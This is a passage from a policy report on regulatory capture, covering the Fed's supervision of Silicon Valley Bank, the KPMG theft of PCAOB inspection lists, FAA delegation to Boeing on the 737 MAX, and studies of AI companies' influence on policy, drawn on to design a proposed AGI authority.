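| November 2021 | Poor stress tests and emergency funding plans | Issued six findings but put off a downgrade |
| June 2022 | Unrealized losses among the highest of any bank | Put the parent company on a watch list |
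| August 2022 | Weak board, risk management and internal audit | Downgraded the bank and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and left a further downgrade for 2023 |
| February 2023 | Unrealized losses equal to 110% of capital | Briefed the Board of Governors |

Different teams produced the May 2021 ratings and the November 2021 findings. The first team mostly knew smaller banks, and often had one person covering liquidity, interest rates and investments. Large-bank specialists joined the second examination and quickly found basic faults. Expertise therefore made a big difference to what examiners noticed, but much less to how fast they acted.

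Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, not counting four consumer protection issues. That was about three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). The total overstates how alert supervisors were to the main danger. Thirteen findings concerned computer systems and data, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners issued that one in November 2022, after most of that year's rise in rates.

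The bank's managers also made the danger look smaller. In August 2022, their stress test indicated that severe withdrawals would leave the bank about $18 billion short of cash within 30 days. In October, they changed the test's assumptions, which cut the cash the test required by about $13 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to check it in 2023. The Fed's reviewers thought it would have been appropriate to order the bank to raise more cash immediately.

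Knowledge of the bank's risks was also spread across the Fed. A surveillance team in Washington warned about the bank's bond losses in June 2022, but in their letter that August, the examiners still treated its large holdings of government-backed bonds as reassuring. It may be that no single examiner saw the whole danger, and the Fed's analysts hadn't considered that depositors could withdraw so much money in a day. But the examiners already had enough evidence to act on the bank's cash shortage.

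### Whether the bank captured its supervisors

Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for lighter rules. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, gave the Senate Banking Committee written testimony in favour of raising the $50 billion threshold above which banks faced stricter standards. Congress raised it in 2018. Other midsized banks also wanted a higher threshold, so it's hard to say how much Becker's efforts mattered. His efforts also aren't evidence that he influenced the bank's examiners.

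Becker's seat on the San Francisco Fed's board, which he took in January 2019, is more troubling because his bank's supervisors worked for an institution he helped to direct. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a safeguard under which officials in Washington, rather than San Francisco, had to rule on the bank's requests to invest abroad. In February 2022 they allowed the bank to put $1.8 billion into its British business, although its lead supervisor and an analyst in Washington had both recommended against it. On this request, the lead supervisor from the San Francisco Fed was stricter than the officials who made the decision.

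The ratings aren't evidence of Becker's influence either, because supervisors had given the bank the top mark for liquidity since 2017, two years before he joined the board. But the official reviews may not have been thorough enough. Critics complained that nobody had examined conflicts of interest between the bank and its supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). One critic, Aaron Klein, said the Fed's 2023 review had left out important facts.

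The inspector general found that supervisors, like the bank's managers, seemed to assume that loyalty would keep depositors at the bank. Supervisors also let the bank's high profits outweigh its weak controls. Both could be signs of cultural capture, but they could equally be honest mistakes, since the managers made the same ones and lost their bank.

### The 2018 law and the change of tone

The 2018 law raised the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Fed choose how to treat banks above $100 billion. The Fed then reserved its more intensive supervision for banks above $100 billion and revised its rules to match in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank was about to cross the old $50 billion threshold, and the Fed estimated that the change delayed intensive supervision by at least three years.

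Examiners planned their work on Silicon Valley Bank with a model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. For 2020, when the bank passed $100 billion, the model's recommended time for liquidity was 50 hours. Examiners spent 6,872 hours on the bank in total that year, fewer than when it was smaller, partly because the Fed cancelled five examinations due to the pandemic. In 2022, under intensive supervision, they spent 24,719 hours.

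The Fed's tone also changed under Randal Quarles, whom President Trump had appointed vice chair for supervision. Quarles wanted supervisors to put less burden on banks and give them more due process. No written policy required examiners to have more proof before criticising a bank, but many told the Fed's reviewers that they felt pressure to do so. In 2021 staff warned the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. In the inspector general's less political account, staff consulted Washington and the California regulator, then decided to monitor the bank's progress instead.

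Several critics reject the Fed's diagnosis. President Biden had appointed Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, to Quarles's old post, so Barr was judging a predecessor from the other party. Davis Polk (2023), a law firm with many bank clients, pointed out that the inspector general blamed the lighter rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and didn't blame Quarles's tone at all. The firm also warned against weakening banks' procedural protections based on Barr's review. The American Action Forum put more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises, which explain why the bonds lost value but not why supervisors were slow to respond.

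bankregblog's *Assorted Thoughts on SVB* raises a more basic objection, doubting that anyone can tell whether supervisors felt inhibited or simply made a mistake. The staff interviews in Barr's review help a little, but staff who had supervised a bank that just failed have an obvious reason to blame their superiors.

The 2018 law explains the thin supervision before 2021 well, but it can't explain the later delays, because the bank was under intensive supervision by then. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), even Barr acknowledged in his review that tougher requirements "may not have prevented" the failure, though he expected that they would have made the bank more resilient.

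### Slow procedure and the demand for proof

In November 2021 the new supervisory team considered a downgrade. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided that the team needed more evidence, because the old team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The downgrade came nine months later and should have led quickly to an enforcement agreement, but the San Francisco Fed, two divisions of the Board and the California regulator all had to work on the draft. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. According to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that work on the agreement began in August 2022 and was unfinished when the bank failed.

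This habit predates Quarles's tenure. The inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that many examiners had spotted the main risks but acted too late. The Federal Reserve itself pointed to the Beim report of 2009, which had criticised the same search for consensus. Quarles's call for more proof may still have made the habit worse.

An examiner's own incentives also favour delay. If she downgrades a profitable bank, she immediately has to defend the decision to the bank's managers and her own. Waiting is safer for her because most weak banks will survive the year, and then nobody will ask why she did nothing. Knowing more about the bank wouldn't change these incentives much. More knowledge would have helped McCarty's official, who deferred to the firm because she didn't know the right answer, but the San Francisco team had already found serious faults and was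 still collecting proof.

Slow procedure is the best supported explanation for the last sixteen months, and political direction probably contributed. Direct capture by the bank has the least evidence, partly because the reviews examined it so little.

### The 2026 review and the Fed's new approach

Michelle Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025, during Trump's second term, and hired the consulting firm Starling to review the bank's failure again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the 2023 review as a quick internal effort with a limited scope. Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September 2026, as Once reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026). Starling found that staff knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 but believed that doing nothing was safer for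 them than acting wrongly, and that it was unclear who had authority to decide.

Starling cleared both the 2018 law and Quarles of blame. Bowman noted that Quarles had left his post in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. That isn't a strong defence, because staff dropped the first enforcement agreement while he was still in office and put off the downgrade a month after he left. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, senators objected that Bowman had voted for the earlier deregulation and was now commissioning a review of it. The Fed hasn't released the full report, and the preliminary version mainly assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). The preliminary version's account of examiners' caution is still credible, since it agrees with what the Fed found under Barr.

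In late 2025, Bowman's Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on banks' procedures and paperwork. This addresses a real weakness, since few of the 31 findings concerned the bonds. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) made a similar criticism soon after the bank failed. The Fed also changed its ratings so that a holding company with one deficient mark out of three can still count as well managed. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only one deficient mark in August 2022, though the bank's own low rating would still have counted against the parent.

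Bowman has also cut the Board's supervision division by about 30%. Since the Starling findings, examination teams must report every month on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which could help by showing where examiners hesitated. In November 2026 she called for faster action on risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026). But the Wall Street Journal had reported in January that some examiners lost assignments after banks complained to Bowman, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. If that is accurate, other examiners will have learned that acting is still risky.

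### Political appointees at an insulated agency

The Fed's insulation didn't keep politics out of supervision. Presidents could influence supervision without giving orders about particular banks, because they choose the vice chair for supervision. Quarles, Barr and Bowman each changed the Fed's approach in a different way. Insulation mainly delayed the president's influence. Quarles kept the post for almost nine months after Biden took office, and it was then vacant until July 2022, including when staff put off the downgrade.

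Protecting a regulator's head from dismissal also makes that person especially useful for the industry to persuade. If banks can get an examiner moved by complaining to the vice chair, they don't need to persuade the examiner, and the vice chair's protection from dismissal makes it harder for anyone else to intervene. An AGI authority with a strong, well-protected head could have the same weakness, so it would need to protect its examiners from its own leaders as well as its leaders from politicians.

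Outside scrutiny of the Fed might have done more to save the bank than greater political control, since elected politicians passed the 2018 law. Kupiec (2023), in testimony to the Senate, suggested two changes that would add scrutiny without letting politicians decide how to rate a bank. The Senate would confirm the Fed's inspector general, and the public could request records from the regional Reserve Banks.

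An AGI authority could also make it harder for officials to delay enforcement by automatically restricting a developer's new releases 90 days after an urgent finding, unless a named official signed a written reason for waiting. Under a similar rule for banks, the two urgent liquidity findings at Silicon Valley Bank would have led to restrictions or a signed waiver by the end of January 2022, more than thirteen months before the bank failed. Officials might respond by labelling fewer findings urgent or by signing every waiver, so auditors would need to check for both.

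## Audit and aircraft regulators that depend on a few firms

The Fed could compare Silicon Valley Bank with other banks of its size, but the regulators of American auditors and aircraft makers have far fewer firms to compare. Those firms also hold much of the expertise the regulators need. Staff from the audit regulator took confidential information to a firm they had inspected, and the aviation regulator let Boeing employees assess the company's aircraft.

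### How the audit regulator works

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each firm's audits every year and must publish the results. The most closely watched figure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence.

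Several features of the PCAOB's design protect it from the audit firms. One is its funding, which comes mainly from a fee on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't pressure it by withholding money. The fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. But these companies are the audit firms' clients, and some may prefer a cheap audit to a thorough one.

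Under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 7211*, exactly two of the five board members must be current or former certified accountants. If one of them is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members may not take payments from an audit firm, apart from a fixed pension. The board can match private-sector pay, and its members face a one-year restriction after they leave, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7211*. But the cap on accountants covers only board members. The inspectors need to know how an audit works, and most people learn that at an audit firm.

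The board's members once had two layers of protection from dismissal. The SEC, the financial markets regulator, appoints them and could remove them only for good cause, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the two layers together left the president with too little authority, as SCOTUSblog's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* explains. The ruling left the PCAOB in place but allowed the SEC to dismiss its members at will.

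### The KPMG case

In 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%) were deficient, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. KPMG admitted the facts of what followed in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied the regulator's secret list of KPMG audits to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, he had lunch with David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, who asked whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to be loyal only to KPMG and to remember who paid him. Sweet handed over the list within days. KPMG had already locked nearly all the audit files, so it could do little more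 than prepare its staff for the inspectors' questions.

Sweet also wanted KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who led inspections at the PCAOB. While he was promoting her application, she sent him a confidential document he had asked for. KPMG hired her that summer. The following March her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, angry that the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

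This time the list arrived early enough to be useful, because KPMG had issued its opinions on these clients but still had up to 45 days to finish assembling the files. Sweet and others reviewed the files of seven banks and proposed revisions. When the inspectors came, they raised no complaints about KPMG's auditing of the banks' general reserves for bad loans, where it had often done poorly. They singled out two of the audits as examples to learn from.

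In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections. Middendorf called it "too good not to use." But one KPMG partner suspected that the firm had inside information when Sweet warned her that an inspection was coming. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The PCAOB then inspected audits of ten other banks for the 2016 cycle and found faulty work on bad-loan reserves in six of them.

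KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019, partly for cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors had lowered the pass mark so far that they passed with fewer than 25% of answers correct. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise staff involved in the misconduct. It was the largest penalty the board had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

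By March 2024 the courts had undone all six criminal convictions, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported. Holder had already served eight months in prison. A jury had convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, and the other four defendants had pleaded guilty. Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, and in 2022 an appeals court ruled in an unrelated case that a regulator's confidential information was not property. Prosecutors then conceded that the inspection lists weren't property either, according to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. A law creating an AGI authority should make it a specific crime to leak or use the authority's test plans, because ordinary fraud law may not cover them.

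Holder's conduct is an unusually clear example of an official helping a firm while she hoped for a job there. The PCAOB's rules did not change in KPMG's favour, however, so the agency as a whole was not captured. A one-year ban on joining KPMG would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless, though the selection criteria might still have been useful. The ban would not have stopped Wada, who never worked for KPMG.

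### Whether hiring from the regulator improves audits

Most moves from the PCAOB to audit firms involve no theft. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, asked whether firms hire PCAOB staff after bad inspections and whether their audits then improve. They used LinkedIn profiles to find 104 people who had left inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB for senior posts at the 11 largest firms. They also collected the results of 2,361 inspections, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality*.

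Audit firms with more deficiencies went on to hire more former PCAOB staff. Firms that hired more of them had fewer deficiencies in the following years, but not in the year the recruits joined. Hendricks and his co-authors interpret the improvement as better auditing, which fits the evidence that financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators.

The delay doesn't rule out cheating. A stolen list is most useful immediately, but at KPMG the stolen information also took a year to affect the results, because the first list came too late. Chance could also explain some of the improvement, since a firm that hires after an exceptionally bad year would probably do better the next year even if it hired nobody. The study supports the claim that former inspectors help firms pass inspections and, more tentatively, that they help firms audit well. It doesn't show how those inspectors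 treated the firms while working for the PCAOB.

### The audit regulator in 2025 and 2026

The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate dropped the provision. The PCAOB's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held several leadership roles at the firm, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Mark Calabria, another new member, had argued for simpler bank rules after the 2008 crisis.

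The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and its chair's pay fell by 52% (Ho, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The board plans a $350 million budget for 2027, subject to the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Fee funding therefore protected the PCAOB from the audit firms, but not from the SEC, the politically appointed body that approves its spending.

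Some of the new board's policies would make it rely more on the firms. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of which audits are risky, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In June 2026 the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The utility advocates of the American states have lasted much longer.

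But none of the 12 outsiders the board chose to advise it on inspections works for a Big Four firm. In November the board also created five specialist enforcement units, including one for the global audit networks (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

The latest inspection results are harder to interpret. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, suspects that the regulator has become lax. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he estimates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and he puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. He also points out that the previous year's four reports all carried the same date, but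 this time the report on EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, came two months after the first two. Kramer speculates that the delay could mean EY persuaded the board to remove some findings.

His calculation can rule out luck but not a change in which audits the PCAOB chose to inspect. The firms may also have improved. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that in September 2025, months before the new board took office, the acting chair described a drop in serious flaws and credited the firms. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* reported that the next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%. So inspectors can't have been lenient with every firm, though they might have been with the most powerful ones.

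Even if inspectors did become more lenient, Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that the firms caused it. An SEC that wanted less regulation could have produced the same result without any persuasion from the firms. The public can't easily check which happened, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret.

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

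The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, and the law has long let it appoint private individuals to make some of the checks. For decades the FAA chose these people one by one, and they reported to it although a manufacturer paid them. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company, and the company picks and manages the employees who act for the FAA.

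The manufacturer first applies for a certificate and agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply. It then writes plans for showing that each part of the aircraft meets those rules, for example by a flight test or a calculation. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. When the FAA delegates a Boeing plan, Boeing's engineers produce the evidence, and other Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether it is good enough. The FAA issues the certificate at the end.

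A regulator can delegate more of its work as a project proceeds. For Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw the approximately 1,500 Boeing employees who were acting for the agency.

### The 737 MAX

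The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed. Faulty readings led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

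In September 2020, an investigation by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee found that Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed playing down MCAS as a new function, because that might mean more training and closer scrutiny during certification. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed with this approach. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

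The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. This pressure is closer to material capture than to a lack of knowledge, because the people judging the aircraft depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected on two other safety questions, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

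A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department had taken a more favorable view in January 2020, finding that delegation was sound and needed improvement rather than replacement. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Boeing later admitted, in a $2.5 billion settlement, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. Even if the FAA had kept every plan for its own review, it could still have missed a fact that Boeing concealed.

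The FAA had a second opportunity after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, it estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It had warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX first and European regulators soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. Foreign regulators had less expertise on this aircraft than the FAA, but they had less reason to defend the FAA's earlier judgement.

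### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the employees a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and assign each of them an adviser. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. Before delegating a decision on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about their systems.

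The law set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had two versions of the MAX still awaiting certification and asked for relief, and Congress exempted both in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots who switch between versions benefit from similar cockpits, but it shows that a manufacturer can seek relief from the legislature even when its regulator is stricter.

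The law also set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, which reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who acted for the FAA, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

### After the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a nearly new MAX on an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The 2020 law's limits on delegated design decisions had little bearing on the accident, because the fault was in manufacturing rather than design certification.

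The FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. Its head, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency had relied too much on checking paperwork. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately, and that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

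The FAA then began to loosen its controls. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it had done the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks, and in October it raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month. But that September it also proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Congress had prohibited such interference nearly five years earlier.

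### Two routes to failure

The PCAOB's own staff carried out its inspections, and people who left for other jobs took its secrets with them. At the FAA, judgement had passed to the manufacturer's employees without their changing jobs. Staff also moved between the FAA and industry. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, had worked for the manufacturers' trade association between two periods at the agency, but a ban on such moves would not have changed who checked MCAS.

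The two failures were also corrected differently. A suspicious partner inside KPMG stopped the use of the lists, and the PCAOB then measured the damage by inspecting ten audits that nobody had prepared for inspection. On the MAX, the warnings inside Boeing did not reach the FAA in time, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after two crashes and foreign pressure. Protecting people who speak up inside the firm would have helped in both cases. The PCAOB also had the advantage of being able to repeat the test cheaply with its own experts.

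### How an AGI authority would compare

| | Audit | Large aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firms | Four | One American maker | A few developers |
| Pace of change | The same clients every year | About five years to certify the MAX | Several new models a year |
| Signs of failure | Often hidden, sometimes for years | A crash that investigators can usually explain | Obvious for some failures, hidden for others |

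A regulator of a few firms can't easily threaten to close one. If a Big Four audit firm collapsed, large companies would have only three to choose from. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners. An AGI authority might be equally reluctant to shut down a frontier developer that many businesses relied on. It would need smaller penalties that it was willing to use, such as delaying one model.

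The speed of AI development would make delegation more tempting. If 50 officials had to assess a new model every month, they might let the developer's staff make most of the judgements, or give the work to licensed private assessors. Delegation would also hand over more discretion than it does in aviation, because the FAA's delegates apply detailed standards built up over decades and an AI assessor would have few. The authority could delegate routine checks but keep any judgement about a new kind of behaviour. It would also have to stop developers from changing a model after the tests. Boeing expanded what MCAS could do during certification, and important FAA staff did not know. One benefit of rapid change is that a departing examiner's knowledge of particular tests would go out of date sooner.

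AI failures would often be less visible than aviation failures. Flight recorders helped investigators connect the two MAX crashes within days, but a weakness in an AI model might stay hidden until someone exploited it. Audit failures can also be hard to see. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that serious errors in published accounts are uncommon, and that the losses around their disclosure amount to about 0.025% of the stock market's average value a year. The PCAOB can therefore learn little about most individual audits from their outcomes, and has to judge firms by its own inspections, which KPMG learned to game. An AGI authority would likewise have to rely on its own tests, especially since the first accident with a dangerous enough model might be catastrophic.

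Surprise tests would help, and a few could be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer passes nearly every test it knows about but would fail 60% of unfamiliar ones. Ten surprise tests would produce at least three failures about 99% of the time. To keep the tests secret, the authority should tell as few people as possible what it will test, and replace any planned tests known to an official who leaves for a developer.

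## Interviews and document studies on industry influence over AI policy

AI companies have been trying to influence governments for several years. Researchers have studied these efforts by interviewing people who work on AI policy and by reading news reports, companies' statements and responses to public consultations. Their work covers the period when governments are still deciding what to regulate, which the histories of banking, audit and aviation mostly leave out.

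### What policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024, mainly about US policy. Wei and colleagues found experts through published lists, web searches and referrals, and looked for a mix of political outlooks. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a charitable foundation. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

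The interviewer showed each expert a table of channels through which an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts separately, and two others settled the disagreements. The table made the answers easier to compare, but it probably also led some experts to name channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The counts therefore measure in how many interviews experts described a channel as important, not how much influence the industry had through it.

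Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems officials discuss and how they think about them. For example, companies told US policymakers that regulation would make the country lose its race with China. Companies also published voluntary safety policies, and some interviewees thought these had in effect set the agenda for regulation. An AGI authority that took its first list of dangerous abilities from such policies would start by checking only for dangers the developers had already considered.

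Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners with legislators, came up in thirteen interviews. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures measure access better than interviews can, but they don't measure whether the lobbying persuaded anyone.

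Ten interviews mentioned academic capture, meaning influence over the researchers whom policymakers consult. University laboratories often lack the computing power to study large models, so they depend on companies that have it and may choose questions that suit those companies. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever had ties to the AI company DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. This suggests that such ties are common, though these people had evidently remained critics.

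Nine interviews covered information management, in which a company chooses what to reveal. The usual example was OpenAI, which published less about its GPT-4 model than about earlier ones. Status came up in seven interviews. Interviewees said some executives told officials that the people who build AI aren't worried about it because they understand it, and dismissed outside experts as out of date. Media capture also came up in seven interviews, according to the study's published abstract. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets, although interviewees said some outlets are very hostile to the technology industry.

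Only one expert mentioned the flood of submissions that Wagner described, and none suggested that regulators had come to identify with AI companies, as Kwak thinks bank regulators did with bankers. This is weak evidence that an AGI authority would be safe from either problem. Nobody in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so companies had no examiners to win over. Several experts expected the revolving door to grow once rules existed. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts were independent of the industry.

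### The fear of weak rules

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts didn't think the industry had already captured US policy.

The experts gave these opinions in early 2024, before the draft laws and agency changes of 2026, but several later events fit their fears. Birhane, Angius and colleagues report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that Britain delayed its AI bill and that the European Commission moved to simplify the EU's AI Act before it was fully in force. Successive drafts of the Act's code of practice grew weaker, until human rights protections became optional. In the United States, the president signed an executive order against state AI laws.

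The experts seem to have judged the direction of policy well. It is harder to say whether industry caused the change, since governments had their own reasons for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many policymakers since 2022 have come to believe that removing safeguards will make their country safer by helping it win the AI race. Companies encouraged this belief, but a politician who already worried about China might have held it without them.

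The interviewees also had their own interests, since many worked for organisations that compete with companies for policymakers' attention. Wei and colleagues propose remedies including independent research funding and better access to policymaking for civil society, which would benefit people like those they interviewed. The interviewees' testimony could still be accurate, but interviews with company lobbyists would have been a useful check, because lobbyists might have described lobbying failures that outsiders never heard about.

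### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of industry capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common justification for industry's position, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

The results depended heavily on who chose the articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. People who study capture tend to share articles about it, so their selection makes these practices look much more prominent in the news than they were in Reuters coverage. But Reuters coverage leaves out private meetings that its reporters don't learn about.

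Capture was also hard to recognise. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the categories are broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One of the most common was disregard for existing laws, such as copyright, but a company can break a law without influencing the officials who enforce it. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't set out to measure how much capture occurs.

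### What companies tell regulators in writing

Public comments are a more direct record, because they preserve what each party told the government. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664, mostly by dropping those shorter than two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When the researchers checked the extracted citations against their own reading, roughly four in five were right.

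Companies cited less technical evidence in their comments than other groups did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were using comments to overwhelm officials with it. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university's. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did, while companies relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

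Companies weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. But 64% of the research companies cited from their own work had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

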